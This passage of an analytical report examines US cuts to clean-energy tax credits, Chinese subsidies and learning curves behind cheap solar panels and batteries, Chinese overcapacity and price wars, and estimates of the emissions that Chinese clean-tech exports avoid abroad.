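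The same act that cut the IRA's tax credits raised the credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent, although Trump had called the chips law "a horrible, horrible thing" in March. Unlike the IRA, the chips law had passed with Republican votes. Chips also differ from clean energy in other ways, including their importance to the armed forces and the fact that no American industry loses sales when chip factories grow. Even so, the contrast suggests that rivalry with China can protect a subsidy that both parties adopted as China policy from the start, though it did much less for the clean-energy credits, which Republicans had always regarded as climate policy.

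### Investment and emissions since the cuts

Companies began cutting back before the law passed. The June letter from House Republicans cites an analysis that counted more than $14 billion of clean-energy projects cancelled or delayed since January 2025, including $4.5 billion cancelled in April. Expected tax changes cannot explain all of this, because some companies were reacting to tariffs or weak demand for electric cars.

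The Treasury then made the remaining credits harder to get. Developers could previously show that they had begun construction by spending 5 percent of a project's cost. In August 2025 the Treasury withdrew this option for all but small solar projects and required physical work instead. In February 2026 it issued interim guidance on calculating the share of equipment that comes from barred companies. Owners of batteries and factories had to work out this share before they could count on the credits.

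The deadlines also gave developers a reason to build sooner. The Energy Information Administration reported in early 2026 that developers planned to add about 43 gigawatts of large solar plants that year, which would be a record. Some of those plants would otherwise have come in 2028 or 2029, so a building boom in 2026 doesn't rule out a large loss later.

Forecasters expect the loss to grow over time. Rhodium Group's *House-passed “One Big Beautiful Bill Act” Deepens Cuts to Clean Energy* described the May version as effectively repealing the most important energy credits. After the final law passed, the firm projected that America would add less than half as much clean power capacity between 2025 and 2035 as it would have under the old rules. Princeton University's REPEAT Project estimated that the law would raise annual American greenhouse-gas emissions by about 190 million tonnes in 2030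 and 470 million in 2035, the latter a little under one percent of current world emissions. It also estimated that the law would reduce investment in electricity and clean fuels by $500 billion over the decade. These estimates all depend partly on assumptions about how quickly developers could have obtained permits and grid connections.

The effect on car sales appeared sooner. Cox Automotive, which tracks the car market, estimated that Americans bought about 438,000 new electric cars in the third quarter of 2025, a record, and about 234,000 in the fourth, after the credit ended. Many buyers had rushed to meet the deadline, so part of the drop was temporary. The research firm Rho Motion, which the Center on Global Energy Policy cites, projected that sales would fall by more than 40 percent through 2030.

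In December 2025 Ford announced that it would move both its battery plants away from electric cars and lay off many of the workers in Kentucky. Before the announcement, many local leaders had told Bergquist and Shepherd that the projects would go ahead even without federal incentives, because the companies had already spent too much to pull out. Some had foreseen a switch to other kinds of batteries, but none had expected layoffs.

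## How Chinese subsidies and price competition made clean technology cheap

The American factories that lost support in 2025 had been competing with Chinese companies whose prices had fallen for two decades. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average price of a solar panel fell by 91 percent worldwide between 2004 and 2019. The OECD's *Subsidies and the solar panel industry* (2026) identifies panel making as the most subsidised industrial sector from 2005 to 2024. Producers in the mostly rich OECD countries had 80 percent of the world market in 2005. The OECD calculates that by 2023 they had less than 10 percent and Chinese producers had more than 90 percent.

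The table gives China's shares of world manufacturing from REN21's *China's Share of Global Manufacturing in Selected Energy Technologies, as of 2025*.

| Technology | China's share |
|---|---|
| Solar panels and their components | 80% (up to 95% at some stages of production) |
| Batteries | 80% |
| Electric vehicles | 75% |
| Wind turbines | 64% (up to 75%, using 2024 data) |

Estimates for wind vary. Bruegel's *China can decarbonise the world* (2025) puts the Chinese share of turbines at 82 percent in 2024.

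### The learning curve

In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Economists write this as

C(Q) = C₀ × (Q / Q₀)⁻ᵇ,

where C₀ is the cost of one unit when the industry has made Q₀ units in total, C(Q) is the cost when it has made Q, and b sets how steeply costs fall. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. The learning rate, or percentage fall with each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2⁻ᵇ.

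*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) puts the rate for solar panels at about 20 percent since the 1970s, which makes b about 0.32. Suppose panels cost $1 a watt when the world has made 100 gigawatts of them. They will cost 80 cents at 200 gigawatts, 64 cents at 400 and 51 cents at 800. The third doubling takes 400 gigawatts of new production, four times as much as the first. Early buyers therefore lower costs the most per panel, and everyone who buys later benefits, including people in countries that paid nothing.

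The formula doesn't explain why costs fall. Workers get better with practice, but factories also grow and designs improve over the same years, and cheaper panels attract more buyers. The research firm BloombergNEF estimates a learning rate of about 18 percent for lithium-ion batteries, according to Full Stack Economics' *Why battery costs have plunged 89 percent since 2010*. *Drive Down the Cost*, by Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, estimates a rate of 9.2 percent for electric-car batteries after separating the effect of manufacturing experience from general technical progress, larger plants and input prices. Three doublings would cut costs by 45 percent at the first rate and 25 percent at the second.

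### From national targets to price wars

China's central government uses its five-year plans to name the industries it wants to favour, and it added solar power in the plan for 2001 to 2005. City governments then started most of the subsidies for factories. They control land and some state-owned companies, and their officials' careers depend partly on local economic growth, so many wanted a solar manufacturer of their own. Wuxi, for example, worked closely with the manufacturer Suntech, and Xinyu with LDK.

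Banares-Sanchez and colleagues searched a database of Chinese laws and regulations and found 78 solar subsidies in 43 of the country's 358 city-regions, the earliest from 2007. In 2018 Hefei offered to pay 12 percent of the cost of a new production line. Other cities gave tax breaks or cheap land, and state-owned banks lent at low rates, as Rhodium Group's *Worlds Apart* describes.

China's first solar factories sold mainly to foreign customers. When the global financial crisis weakened demand abroad and threatened the industry, the central government built a market at home. It subsidised solar installations from 2009, and from 2011 it guaranteed solar farms a fixed, above-market price for their electricity, known as a feed-in tariff.

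Cheap credit and growing markets attracted many companies. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues counted 1,718 Chinese panel makers between 2004 and 2020, and the industry's output grew by 76 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. The companies made similar panels, so they competed mostly on price. Once a company has paid for its machines, selling panels at a price just above the cost of materials and wages loses less money than leaving the factory idle, so prices can stay below full cost for years.

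Normally the weakest companies would keep closing until prices recovered. The OECD thinks state support may have helped Chinese producers stay in business, while many in other countries closed, shrank or sold themselves to competitors.

Chinese battery makers had more protection. From 2013 the government subsidised electric-car buyers, but it kept foreign battery makers off the lists of products that qualified. From 2018 it also required car manufacturers to make a minimum share of electric vehicles, and those that exceeded it could sell credits to those that fell short. Barwick and colleagues found that favouring local batteries helped Chinese suppliers at the expense of consumers and foreign suppliers. SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a Stanford University summary of their work, explains that the local-battery rule let the Chinese companies BYD and CATL gain production experience while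 their technology was still catching up. Barwick and colleagues estimate that China would have been worse off if it had introduced the rule five years later.

### What made prices fall

Kavlak and her colleagues broke panel costs down into engineering components such as silicon, wafer size and plant size, and Trancik summarised the causes of the fall in costs in a conference abstract. In *Demanding Innovation*, Gerarden (2022) modelled competition among 15 manufacturers to study the effect of subsidies for panel buyers. The table compares their results with those of two other studies.

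| Study | Period | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trancik | 2001–2012 | Causes of the fall in panel costs | About 40% research and development, about 40% larger plants |
| Gerarden | 2010–2015 | Solar installations if no government had subsidised buyers | 78% lower |
| Banares-Sanchez and colleagues | 2004–2020 | Share of the fall in panel prices due to Chinese city subsidies | 40–50% |
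| OECD | 2005–2024 | Subsidies as a share of panel makers' revenue | 3.2%, against 0.9% across 15 industries |

These percentages are not shares of a single total. If a Chinese subsidy paid for a larger factory, the resulting saving would count as a subsidy effect in one study and as an economy of scale in another.

Such savings can be large. Kavlak and colleagues assume that the cost per panel of labour, electricity, maintenance and depreciation is proportional to plant size raised to the power of −0.27. A typical plant made about 81,000 panels a year in 2001 and 3.35 million in 2012, or 41 times as many. In their model, this growth cut those costs to about 37 percent of their 2001 level (41^(−0.27)).

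To isolate the effect of subsidies, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues compared cities that introduced them with a weighted mix of cities that had developed similarly beforehand but never introduced them. Subsidies raised solar patents by 64 percent on average, and output, exports and the number of companies also rose. When the researchers removed the subsidies from a model of the whole Chinese solar market, prices still fell, but only about half as far.

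By one estimate, each dollar of subsidy brought China $1.65 in benefits, or $3.24 including the value of lower emissions. The first figure seems generous, because it counts the industry's extra revenue instead of its profit. This treats spending on wages and materials as a gain, even though the workers and materials could have produced something else. Spending most of the money on innovation would have raised the return to an estimated $5.24 before climate benefits, since companies learn from one another's discoveries.

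In a 2026 summary, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues attribute the rest of the changes to growing energy demand in China and abroad. Foreign governments had subsidised some of that demand. Germany's feed-in tariff gave manufacturers a large market and a reason to improve their panels. Gerarden estimates that 86 percent of the extra solar power that resulted from those improvements in 2010 to 2015 was installed outside Germany. Project Syndicate's *The birth of a power source*, written while Germany was still paying most of the cost, predicted that the world would one day thank Germany for affordable solar power. China's subsidies probably did more to lower prices than any other country's, but its early exporters depended on purchases that other governments subsidised.

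If companies had passed on to customers the full 3.2 percent in subsidies that the OECD reports, panels would have been only about 3 percent cheaper, whereas prices fell by 91 percent. But the OECD's figure is a worldwide average, and Chinese producers received the most. Subsidies also encouraged companies to build factories that they might not otherwise have built, and those factories brought larger scale, more experience and eventually a glut. The OECD concludes that innovation and scale alone cannot explain the fall in prices.

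The amount of support Chinese companies received is disputed. The South China Morning Post reported in June 2026 that the OECD had found subsidies to Chinese companies to be three to eight times as large as those to foreign competitors, and had attributed nearly 60 percent of Chinese companies' recent gains in overseas market share to state support. Beijing rejected the findings, which cover many industries besides clean technology.

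Zhu He and Guo Kai, of the China Finance 40 Forum, replied in Pekingnology's *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated* that growth now depends more on companies' own cash flow, equity and profits than on cheap credit. Caixin Global's *Economist challenges OECD view that subsidies fueled China's emerging industries* (2026) reports that Guo also objects to the OECD's assumptions about bank lending. Those assumptions matter because counting a cheap loan as a subsidy requires estimating the interest the company would otherwise have paid. The objection applies less to the solar study by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, who inferred the size of the subsidies from their effects on local companies.

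Batteries also benefited from subsidies and experience together. In the model by Barwick and colleagues, according to the University of Chicago, subsidies alone would raise global electric-car sales by 29.9 percent, while subsidies combined with learning by doing would raise them by 170 percent. Manufacturers would have gained some experience without subsidies, so subsidies do not account for all of that difference.

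### Whether rivalry with the United States was the cause

Most of the fall in solar costs came before relations between Washington and Beijing turned hostile. Kavlak and colleagues put the cost of a panel at $29.07 a watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars. The cost had therefore fallen 96 percent five years before Trump first took office. Obama's 2009 warnings about a clean-energy race responded to China's expansion, so they cannot have started that expansion.

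Economic growth explains the early Chinese policies better than rivalry with the United States does. City officials could help their careers by attracting factories, whatever happened in Washington, and most of the first city subsidies supported production. When the central government decided to create a home market, it also rescued an export industry that had lost customers. *Green technology*, by the German China research institute MERICS, describes Chinese policymakers as having two aims, economic growth and lower emissions.

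Noah Gordon lists cleaner air and less imported fuel among China's motives, but these fit some technologies better than others. Electric cars reduce the need for imported oil, while solar panels do little to reduce it because China generates most of its electricity from coal. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues found that only subsidies for installing panels clearly reduced local pollution. Cities adopted more of these subsidies after 2010, possibly because they were concerned about smog, wanted customers for Chinese factories, or both.

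China did want to lead the industry, but its targets were not mainly American. When it kept foreign batteries out of its subsidy scheme, the companies that lost were largely Japanese and South Korean. A government that wants exports behaves much like one that wants to overtake the United States, so China's policies do not fully show which motive was behind them. But growth and exports were reason enough to build the factories, and China would probably have built most of them without an American rival.

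There is a stronger case that competition inside China helped. Xing, Liu and Zhang attribute the rise of China's electric-car industry to intense competition between companies combined with government policy. The effect of competition between cities is harder to assess. When Banares-Sanchez and colleagues replaced the cities' subsidies in their model with one national scheme that cost the same, the results hardly changed. The subsidies therefore did not need competition between cities to work, although cities might have spent less without the pressure to compete.

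Security now seems to matter more in Chinese policy. Rhodium Group reports that China's latest five-year plan treats solar panels, electric cars and batteries as a strategic buffer for its supply chains. Rivalry may therefore be a stronger reason to keep Chinese factories open than it was to build them.

### Overcapacity

Overcapacity is factory capacity well above what companies can sell at prices that cover their costs. Chinese factories can make about 1,500 gigawatts of solar cells a year, according to Rhodium Group. Bruegel cites a figure of 380 gigawatts for the solar power installed worldwide in the first half of 2025, when Chinese developers were rushing to finish projects before guaranteed electricity prices ended. Even at that pace, a full year of installations worldwide would have used only about half of what China could make.

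The surplus is smaller when measured against climate goals. Bruegel argues that China has overcapacity because global demand is far below what reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 would require. Even when there are too many factories for their owners to make a profit, their output can help the climate if someone pays for the panels and connects them to the grid.

Rhodium Group describes the electric-car market for batteries as oversaturated, but battery makers have found another market in grid storage. Plants that serve the storage market, including those that serve both markets, accounted for nearly two-thirds of the battery investment announced in China in 2025, compared with about 15 percent in 2021. If companies complete every project under construction or announced, China's capacity to make battery cells will nearly double by 2030. How much of that capacity becomes surplus depends largely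 on how quickly demand for storage grows.

The price of Chinese solar panels fell by 60 percent between 2022 and 2024. Learning can explain only a small part of that. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by 20 percent, a 60 percent fall takes about four doublings, so the total number of panels ever made would have had to grow about 16-fold in two years. Much of the price cut came out of manufacturers' profits. Bruegel reports that their operating income fell by 200 percent over the same period, which means that profits turned into losses of the same size. By 2024 several companies were selling panels below their break-even price, according to the OECD, and the industry was cutting jobs.

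Buyers still benefit when panels sell below cost, but such prices cannot last unless the state, banks or shareholders cover the losses. These prices are also a poor guide to how cheaply other countries could make panels.

### The campaign against price wars

Chinese officials call this kind of competition "involution", meaning that companies work ever harder without getting ahead. In 2024 the government required companies to fund at least 30 percent of the cost of each new solar factory with their owners' money instead of loans. In 2025 it pressed manufacturers to stop selling at a loss, and producers of polysilicon, the purified silicon used in most panels, began to coordinate their output.

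Polysilicon prices rose 38.9 percent between the start of 2025 and November, but panel prices rose only 2.3 percent, according to PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon leaders warned off coordination over monopoly concerns* (2026). The companies in between in the supply chain absorbed most of the increase because they also had too much capacity.

The six largest polysilicon producers then planned to raise about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) to buy and idle roughly a third of the country's capacity. pv magazine's *China's competition regulator halts $7 billion plan to consolidate polysilicon industry* (2026) reports that the regulator stopped the plan on 6 January 2026 and forbade agreements on prices or output. The government wanted an end to ruinously low prices, but the ban removed the most direct way for companies to raise them. Within three days of the decision, polysilicon futures had fallen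 to 51,300 yuan a tonne. By May polysilicon was selling for 35,000 to 36,000 yuan a tonne, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026).

A tax change raised panel prices more. China announced that from April it would stop refunding a 9 percent tax on exported panels, and foreign buyers hurried to order before the deadline. According to pv magazine's *China PV module prices expected to hit $0.12/W in H2* (2026), export prices rose by more than 30 percent in January alone, and the rush could leave less demand for later in the year.

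Rhodium Group estimates that investment in clean-technology factories in China has also fallen, by nearly 70 percent from its 2023 peak of $189 billion. Solar investment was about $16 billion in 2025, down 80 percent. Lower investment slows the growth of the surplus, but existing factories remain, and another 458 gigawatts of solar-cell capacity is still under construction. This helps explain why the fall in investment has done little to raise prices.

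Many companies have sought higher profit margins abroad, despite foreign duties. Chinese exports of electric cars, lithium batteries and solar cells reached $118.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 51.6 percent from a year earlier, according to Caixin Global.

Rhodium Group judged that the campaign had "fizzled out", but polysilicon producers tried again later in 2026. Eight of them signed an agreement in August and met in October to discuss production cuts, according to pv magazine's *Chinese polysilicon producers weigh price floor, output cuts amid oversupply* (2026). They reportedly settled on a minimum price of 43,000 yuan a tonne, about a fifth above the May price but below January's contract prices.

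Polysilicon output fell from 120,400 tonnes in September to about 105,000 in October, according to pv magazine's *Outcome pending on polysilicon action* (2026). But unsold stocks still exceeded 560,000 tonnes, more than five months of production at October's rate. SMM, a Shanghai metals research firm, doubts in *Weekend Polysilicon Industry Meeting Held Again!* that the minimum price will hold for long. It adds that solar developers can hardly afford higher panel prices, because they have lost their subsidies and earn little from their electricity.

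## How much Chinese surplus production has cut emissions elsewhere

China exports many of its surplus solar panels, which then produce electricity that coal or gas plants might otherwise have produced. Analysts call the result avoided emissions, meaning emissions that would have occurred without a given product or policy. Nobody can measure them directly, because they depend on what buyers would have done instead.

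The best-known estimate for Chinese exports comes from *China's clean-energy exports in 2024 alone will cut overseas CO2 by 1%* (Myllyvirta, 2025), an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Lauri Myllyvirta, lead analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air in Finland, calculates that the solar equipment, batteries, electric vehicles and wind turbines China exported in 2024 will cut emissions outside China by 220 million tonnes of CO2 a year, or about 1 percent. Including the factories and power projects that Chinese companies announced abroad in 2023 and 2024 raises the figure to 350 million tonnes, or 1.5 percent.

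| Source of the saving | Million tonnes of CO2 a year |
|---|---|
| Exported solar equipment | About 200 |
| Exported electric vehicles and batteries | About 15 |
| Exported wind turbines | About 7 |
| Chinese-owned factories abroad | 90 |
| Power projects abroad with Chinese investors | 40 |

The first three figures are Myllyvirta's totals for each technology minus the overseas projects. Solar equipment accounts for about nine-tenths of the emissions saving from exports.

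### How the estimate works

For solar and wind power, Myllyvirta calculates

annual saving = capacity × 8,760 hours × utilisation × carbon intensity.

The estimate uses the average utilisation and carbon intensity of the country that buys the equipment. Utilisation is the share of its maximum output that a panel or turbine produces over a year, and carbon intensity is the CO2 a country's power stations release per kilowatt-hour. At 15 percent utilisation, one gigawatt of panels produces about 1.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The average carbon intensity in China's export markets is 395 grams per kilowatt-hour, so those panels would avoid about 520,000 tonnes of CO2 a year.

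Myllyvirta calculates the saving from an electric car by taking the emissions of the petrol or diesel car it replaces, 3.45 tonnes over 15,000 kilometres, and subtracting the emissions from generating the 3,150 kilowatt-hours that the electric car uses. At 395 grams per kilowatt-hour, the saving is 2.2 tonnes a year. The saving falls to zero at about 1,095 grams, so in his analysis electric cars save nothing in Uzbekistan and Botswana, where electricity is very carbon-intensive.

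Making the exported goods released about 110 million tonnes of CO2 in China, half of what they save in a year. On average, solar panels offset the emissions from their manufacture in four months, wind turbines in two years, and electric vehicles and batteries in three years. Myllyvirta expects the goods to save 4 billion tonnes over their lifetimes, about 36 times the emissions from making them.

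Using the average carbon intensity of a country's electricity can bias the result in either direction. This method counts almost no saving from panels in Sweden or Ethiopia, where electricity is already almost carbon-free, even if the panels prevent new gas plants. New solar power usually replaces coal or gas, so Myllyvirta considers his method conservative. But it can overstate the saving where panels provide electricity that people previously lacked. About 600 million Africans have no electricity, according to *Behind "overcapacity" claim*, an article by China's state news agency, Xinhua. A panel that gives a home its first electricity may replace only some kerosene or diesel.

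The figure for overseas factories is weaker because it assumes that companies build everything they announce. *From Pledges to Plants?*, a Rhodium Group study (Meyer, Hanemann and Lam, 2026), counts $173 billion of Chinese clean-technology investment announced abroad since 2014. Companies had completed only $85 billion of it by the end of 2025. Some of the rest is still under construction, but companies have cancelled 60 percent of the electric-vehicle investment they announced in the United States. In early 2026 the British government blocked a $2 billion wind-turbine factory in Scotland on national security grounds. If companies built only half of the factories in Myllyvirta's estimate, his total would fall from 350 million to about 305 million tonnes, or 1.3 percent.

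CREA has since estimated that exports from 2025 will avoid 374 million tonnes of CO2 a year and 6.9 billion over their lifetimes, according to Reuters' *China's clean tech exports avoided more CO2 than UK emitted* (2026). The lifetime figure is 31 percent higher than the one for 2024, which implies about 5.3 billion tonnes for that year instead of the 4 billion that Myllyvirta first published. CREA therefore seems to have changed its data or method, and part of the increase from 4 billion to 6.9 billion may come from that change.

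For 2026, CREA expects a cut of 450 million tonnes a year, or 2 percent of emissions outside China. Independent experts told the Associated Press that the estimate was in line with the scale of China's exports but that they could not validate the data, according to Boston 25 News' *China's record-breaking exports of clean tech are making a big dent in emissions* (2026).

The emissions cuts from each year's exports add up, because a panel sold in 2024 still produces electricity in 2026. By CREA's figures, three years of exports would together avoid more than 1 billion tonnes a year, nearly 3 percent of the world's fossil emissions.

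### If other factories had made half the panels

All these figures compare Chinese exports with a world in which buyers got no such equipment at all. In reality, some buyers would have found panels elsewhere, and others would have waited until prices fell. Suppose this is true of a share s of the exported panels, that these buyers would have got their panels d years later, and that panels last L years before their owners replace them. The fraction of the lifetime solar saving that Chinese exports can claim is then

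1 − s × (1 − d / L).

If other factories would have made the panels in the same year, d is zero. Myllyvirta's lifetime total equals about 18 years of savings at the first year's rate, so the table uses 18 years as the life of every product. It assumes nobody else would have supplied the exported cars, batteries and turbines.

| What would have happened without the Chinese exports | Saving in the first year | Saving over the products' lives |
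|---|---|---|
| Buyers get no panels | 220 million tonnes | 4.0 billion tonnes |
| Other factories make half the panels at once | 120 million tonnes | 2.2 billion tonnes |
| Buyers get half the panels five years later | 220 million tonnes | 2.7 billion tonnes |

On the fairly pessimistic assumption that other factories would have made half the panels if China had not, China's 2024 exports would have cut emissions outside China by about 0.5 percent a year instead of 1 percent. That smaller cut would still offset the 110 million tonnes from manufacturing within a year. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of China's exports, because the other factories would also have released some CO2.

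Whether other producers could have replaced half of the solar panels China supplied abroad depends on when the imagined alternative begins. Bruegel calculates that China supplied 91 percent of the panels installed outside China in 2024. Other producers would have had to increase their supply about sixfold to replace half of those, which they could not have done within a year. But if China had never built its surplus, OECD producers, who still dominated the market in 2005, would have had two decades to expand, and some of the factories that later closed might have survived.

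CREA's latest analysis found that Chinese exports had, overall, created new markets instead of displacing existing producers, though they also drove down prices and cut other producers' revenues, according to Reuters' *China clean tech exports to cut global emissions by Brazil-sized amount in 2026*. The finding about new markets supports CREA's larger estimates, but because it concerns existing producers, it cannot show how many factories foreign companies would have built if panels had stayed expensive.

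India and Türkiye are becoming centres for manufacturing solar panels, according to Semafor's *Global clean-energy trade reaches record high*, although they import the cells. Factories worldwide can already make more than twice as much clean technology as people buy, so Chinese exports may become easier to replace than they were in 2024.

### What buyers gained

Pakistan imported 17 gigawatts of Chinese solar equipment in 2025, about as much as Germany installed that year, according to Reuters' *How China's clean-tech machine is transforming the global climate fight*. Cheap panels offered Pakistanis a way around years of power shortages. Latitude Media, an energy news site, puts the country's imports at more than 50 gigawatts, evidently over several years, and says buyers wanted protection from volatile fuel prices. Solar exports to South Asia accounted for almost a third of the avoided emissions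 CREA calculated for 2025.

Ethiopia chose electric cars for a similar reason. It banned imports of combustion-engine cars in 2024, mainly to reduce its fuel bill. Because Ethiopia's electricity is almost carbon-free, an electric car there avoids nearly all of the 3.45 tonnes a year in Myllyvirta's example, and by his method a solar panel there avoids nothing. Mathias Larsen of the London School of Economics told Reuters that no one in Ethiopia was asking for money from the UN climate talks, because "the economics have just switched."

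Solar panels matter more elsewhere in Africa. Myllyvirta expects China's 2024 exports and announced investments to cut emissions by about 3 percent a year in sub-Saharan Africa and 4.5 percent in the Middle East and North Africa. South Africa is one of the ten countries where the exports cut emissions most, and there too power shortages led people to buy panels. According to Latitude Media, sub-Saharan imports of Chinese solar equipment have since risen by 37 percent in a year.

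Some of the imported panels may not be in use yet. *La Cina riduce le emissioni e la svolta arriva dall'economia* (2026), an Italian post on Beppe Grillo's blog, cites the energy think tank Ember's figures of 23 gigawatts for Chinese panel exports to Africa over twelve months and 17 gigawatts for expected African installations in 2026. The figures are second-hand and may cover different periods, but if the gap is real, some panels are still in warehouses and not yet cutting emissions.

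Reuters also compared the $132 billion in clean technology and investment that China sent developing countries in 2025 with the $137 billion in climate finance that rich countries provided in 2024. Reuters concedes that the two are not directly comparable, and about $92 billion of the Chinese total is ordinary sales. The comparison still shows that buyers in poor countries now pay for equipment that climate negotiators once assumed they could not afford.

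Public opinion in these countries is favourable too. Chatham House's *Almost 70% of people globally are comfortable with their government buying Chinese-made clean technologies* (2025) reports a survey of 31,960 people in 33 markets. Support was highest in sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, and lowest in Europe and North America. The survey was online, so it missed many people without electricity.

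### The energy shock of 2026

In 2026, war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. Fuel prices rose, and countries that import most of their energy turned to Chinese equipment. In March China exported a record 68 gigawatts of solar equipment, twice as much as in February, according to Ember figures in Express News' *China Solar Exports* (2026). Fifty countries imported record amounts from China. A rush to beat the April deadline for export tax refunds also raised the total, so the war explains only part of the increase.

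Exports continued to grow after the deadline. According to CREA, exports of electric vehicles grew 61 percent in the first nine months of 2026, wind turbines 45 percent, batteries 39 percent and solar equipment 22 percent. The Philippines became the second-largest buyer of Chinese solar exports in the first quarter, and Laos, Thailand and Vietnam introduced incentives for solar panels and electric cars.

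Estimates of total exports in the first half of 2026 differ because they cover different products. Caixin's *China's Green Tech Exports Surge* (2026) covers the narrowest range.

| Source | Products | Exports, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caixin | Electric vehicles, lithium batteries, solar cells | $118.4 billion |
| Reuters | The same technologies and wind turbines | $128 billion |
| Latitude Media, citing Ember | A broader range of clean technology | $140 billion |

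Export values are a poor measure of the emissions that exports avoid. Electric vehicles accounted for $52.1 billion, or 44 percent, of Caixin's export total, but vehicles and batteries together provided only about 7 percent of the annual emissions savings from exports in Myllyvirta's figures for 2024. Solar panels are cheap relative to the emissions they avoid, so a fall in their price can reduce the value of exports even as the climate benefit grows.

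Global spending on clean technology also fell even as exports rose. Rhodium Group (2026) found that clean investment in the first half of the year was 17 percent lower than a year earlier. Exports probably rose partly because Chinese developers were installing far fewer panels at home, which left more for foreign buyers.

Surplus capacity probably helped in this crisis. An industry already running at full output could not have doubled its shipments in a month, and buyers would have faced higher prices or long waits. But much of the demand came from the war, not from Chinese subsidies or rivalry with the United States.

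### Coal, waste and dependence

The strongest doubts about China's contribution concern its own coal use. Its power stations emit 580 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, about 50% more than the average in its export markets, so making a solar panel in China usually emits more than making one elsewhere. Those emissions are still small compared with what the panel saves. Eco-Business' *Clean energy now a record share of China’s GDP* reports CREA's finding that making solar equipment, batteries and electric vehicles, for all markets, added 0.9 percentage points to the growth of China's emissions in 2024. CREA calls that effect limited, but it matters because China's total emissions have barely changed since early 2024.

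The trend in China's power sector has reversed twice in two years. The table combines data from Carbon Brief's *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months*, Myllyvirta's *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (2026), and the German news agency dpa-AFX's *Chinas CO2-Ausstoß laut Analyse deutlich gesunken*.

| Period | Change from a year earlier |
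|---|---|
| 2025 | Power-sector emissions down 1.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Power-sector emissions up 3.0% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Coal-fired generation down 3.3%, total CO2 emissions down 3.1% |

Over the first nine months of 2026, China's total emissions fell by about 0.5 percent. Some of that drop may not last, as Myllyvirta told AFP he expected oil use to rebound if prices fell, according to Arab News' *China sees fastest emissions drop since COVID-19 due to Mideast war* (2026).

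Power-sector emissions rose in the first half of the year because winds were weak and China wasted more of its solar and wind power. This waste, called curtailment, occurs when grid operators turn down solar and wind farms because the grid cannot use their output. It results mainly from the way China runs its electricity market. Coal plants receive prices fixed months in advance, plus payments for being available, so their owners gain little by reducing output when the sun shines. Power lines between provinces also run on schedules set long before anyone knows the weather.

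Bruegel reports that curtailment can exceed 30 percent in some western provinces, which affects whether a surplus panel cuts more emissions there or abroad. A panel in China displaces dirtier electricity than one in the average export market. If both would otherwise supply the same amount of power, that advantage disappears once China's grid wastes about 32 percent of the Chinese panel's output (1 − 395/580). Curtailment may also increase in importing countries. Myllyvirta's method uses each country's average utilisation so far, but a weak grid in Pakistan or South Africa may waste more midday power as people add panels.

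China is also still building coal plants. In the first half of 2026 it opened 30 gigawatts, the most since 2016, and retired less than 3 gigawatts. Another 204 gigawatts were under construction. Companies proposed or revived a further 161 gigawatts in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). New plants raise emissions only if they run, and Chinese coal plants ran for fewer hours on average in the third quarter. But the owners of the new plants will want to use them, which makes it harder for the solar panels that stay in China to replace coal.

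China's coal plants do not cancel the savings abroad. Their emissions count against those savings only to the extent that clean energy exports caused them, and making the exported goods produces only about 1 percent of China's fossil emissions. China would need most of its coal power even if it exported no panels.

Emissions figures do not capture the risk of depending on one supplier. A country that relies on China for nine-tenths of its new panels has few alternatives if Beijing restricts exports, as it has already done with some minerals. Local production does not always reduce this dependence, since Meyer and colleagues found that solar factories in Southeast Asia depend heavily on Chinese inputs. They also report that Chinese investment crowded out other companies in Indonesian nickel processing. Muyi Yang, an analyst at Ember, is more optimistic, noting that Southeast Asian companies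 are moving from assembling panels to making cells and silicon.

Importing countries keep most of the business. In 2024 China exported $177 billion of clean-energy equipment, while Myllyvirta estimates that the solar farms, wind farms and electric vehicles abroad that used Chinese components were worth about $720 billion. Panels made up about a quarter of the cost of a large solar farm, and much of the rest went to development, installation and other equipment. A country can therefore lose its panel makers and still gain jobs from cheap panels, although the workers who lose their jobs seldom get the new ones.

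### How much the surplus added

How much the surplus cut emissions depends on how many people bought panels only because the surplus had pushed prices below cost. Panel prices fell by 60 percent between 2022 and 2024. Suppose that without the surplus they would have fallen by only 20 percent, as they do when cumulative production doubles. Panels would then have cost twice as much in 2024. Since they made up about a quarter of the cost of a large solar farm, the farm would have cost about 25 percent more.

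No published study appears to estimate how much less solar power buyers abroad would have installed if it had cost 25 percent more. If their purchases fell in inverse proportion to cost, they would have installed 20 percent less (1 − 1/1.25). If they were twice as sensitive to cost, they would have installed 36 percent less (1 − 1/1.25²). On these assumptions, the surplus accounts for roughly 40 to 70 million of the 200 million tonnes of avoided emissions that Myllyvirta attributes to solar exports from 2024. The rest would have come from ordinary growth in demand and earlier cost declines.

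The true figure could lie outside this range. Families in Pakistan who pay for panels with their savings probably react more strongly to prices than German developers waiting for a grid connection. Dialogue Earth's *Why China’s clean energy need not fear US tariffs* reports that the volume of Chinese solar equipment sold to developing countries grew by 70 percent in 2023, as prices collapsed. But if prices in 2022 were temporarily high, the glut had less effect than the calculation suggests.

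China's longer industrial expansion accounts for more of the emissions cuts elsewhere than the recent glut does. The city subsidies that Banares-Sanchez and colleagues studied caused up to half of the long fall in panel prices, and that fall made solar power affordable in poor countries. Myllyvirta says nobody foresaw five years ago the current growth of solar power and electric cars in emerging countries. But China would probably have built most of its factories without rivalry with the United States, so the rivalry accounts for only a small part of the emissions they have saved.

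## Tariffs, countervailing duties and mineral export controls

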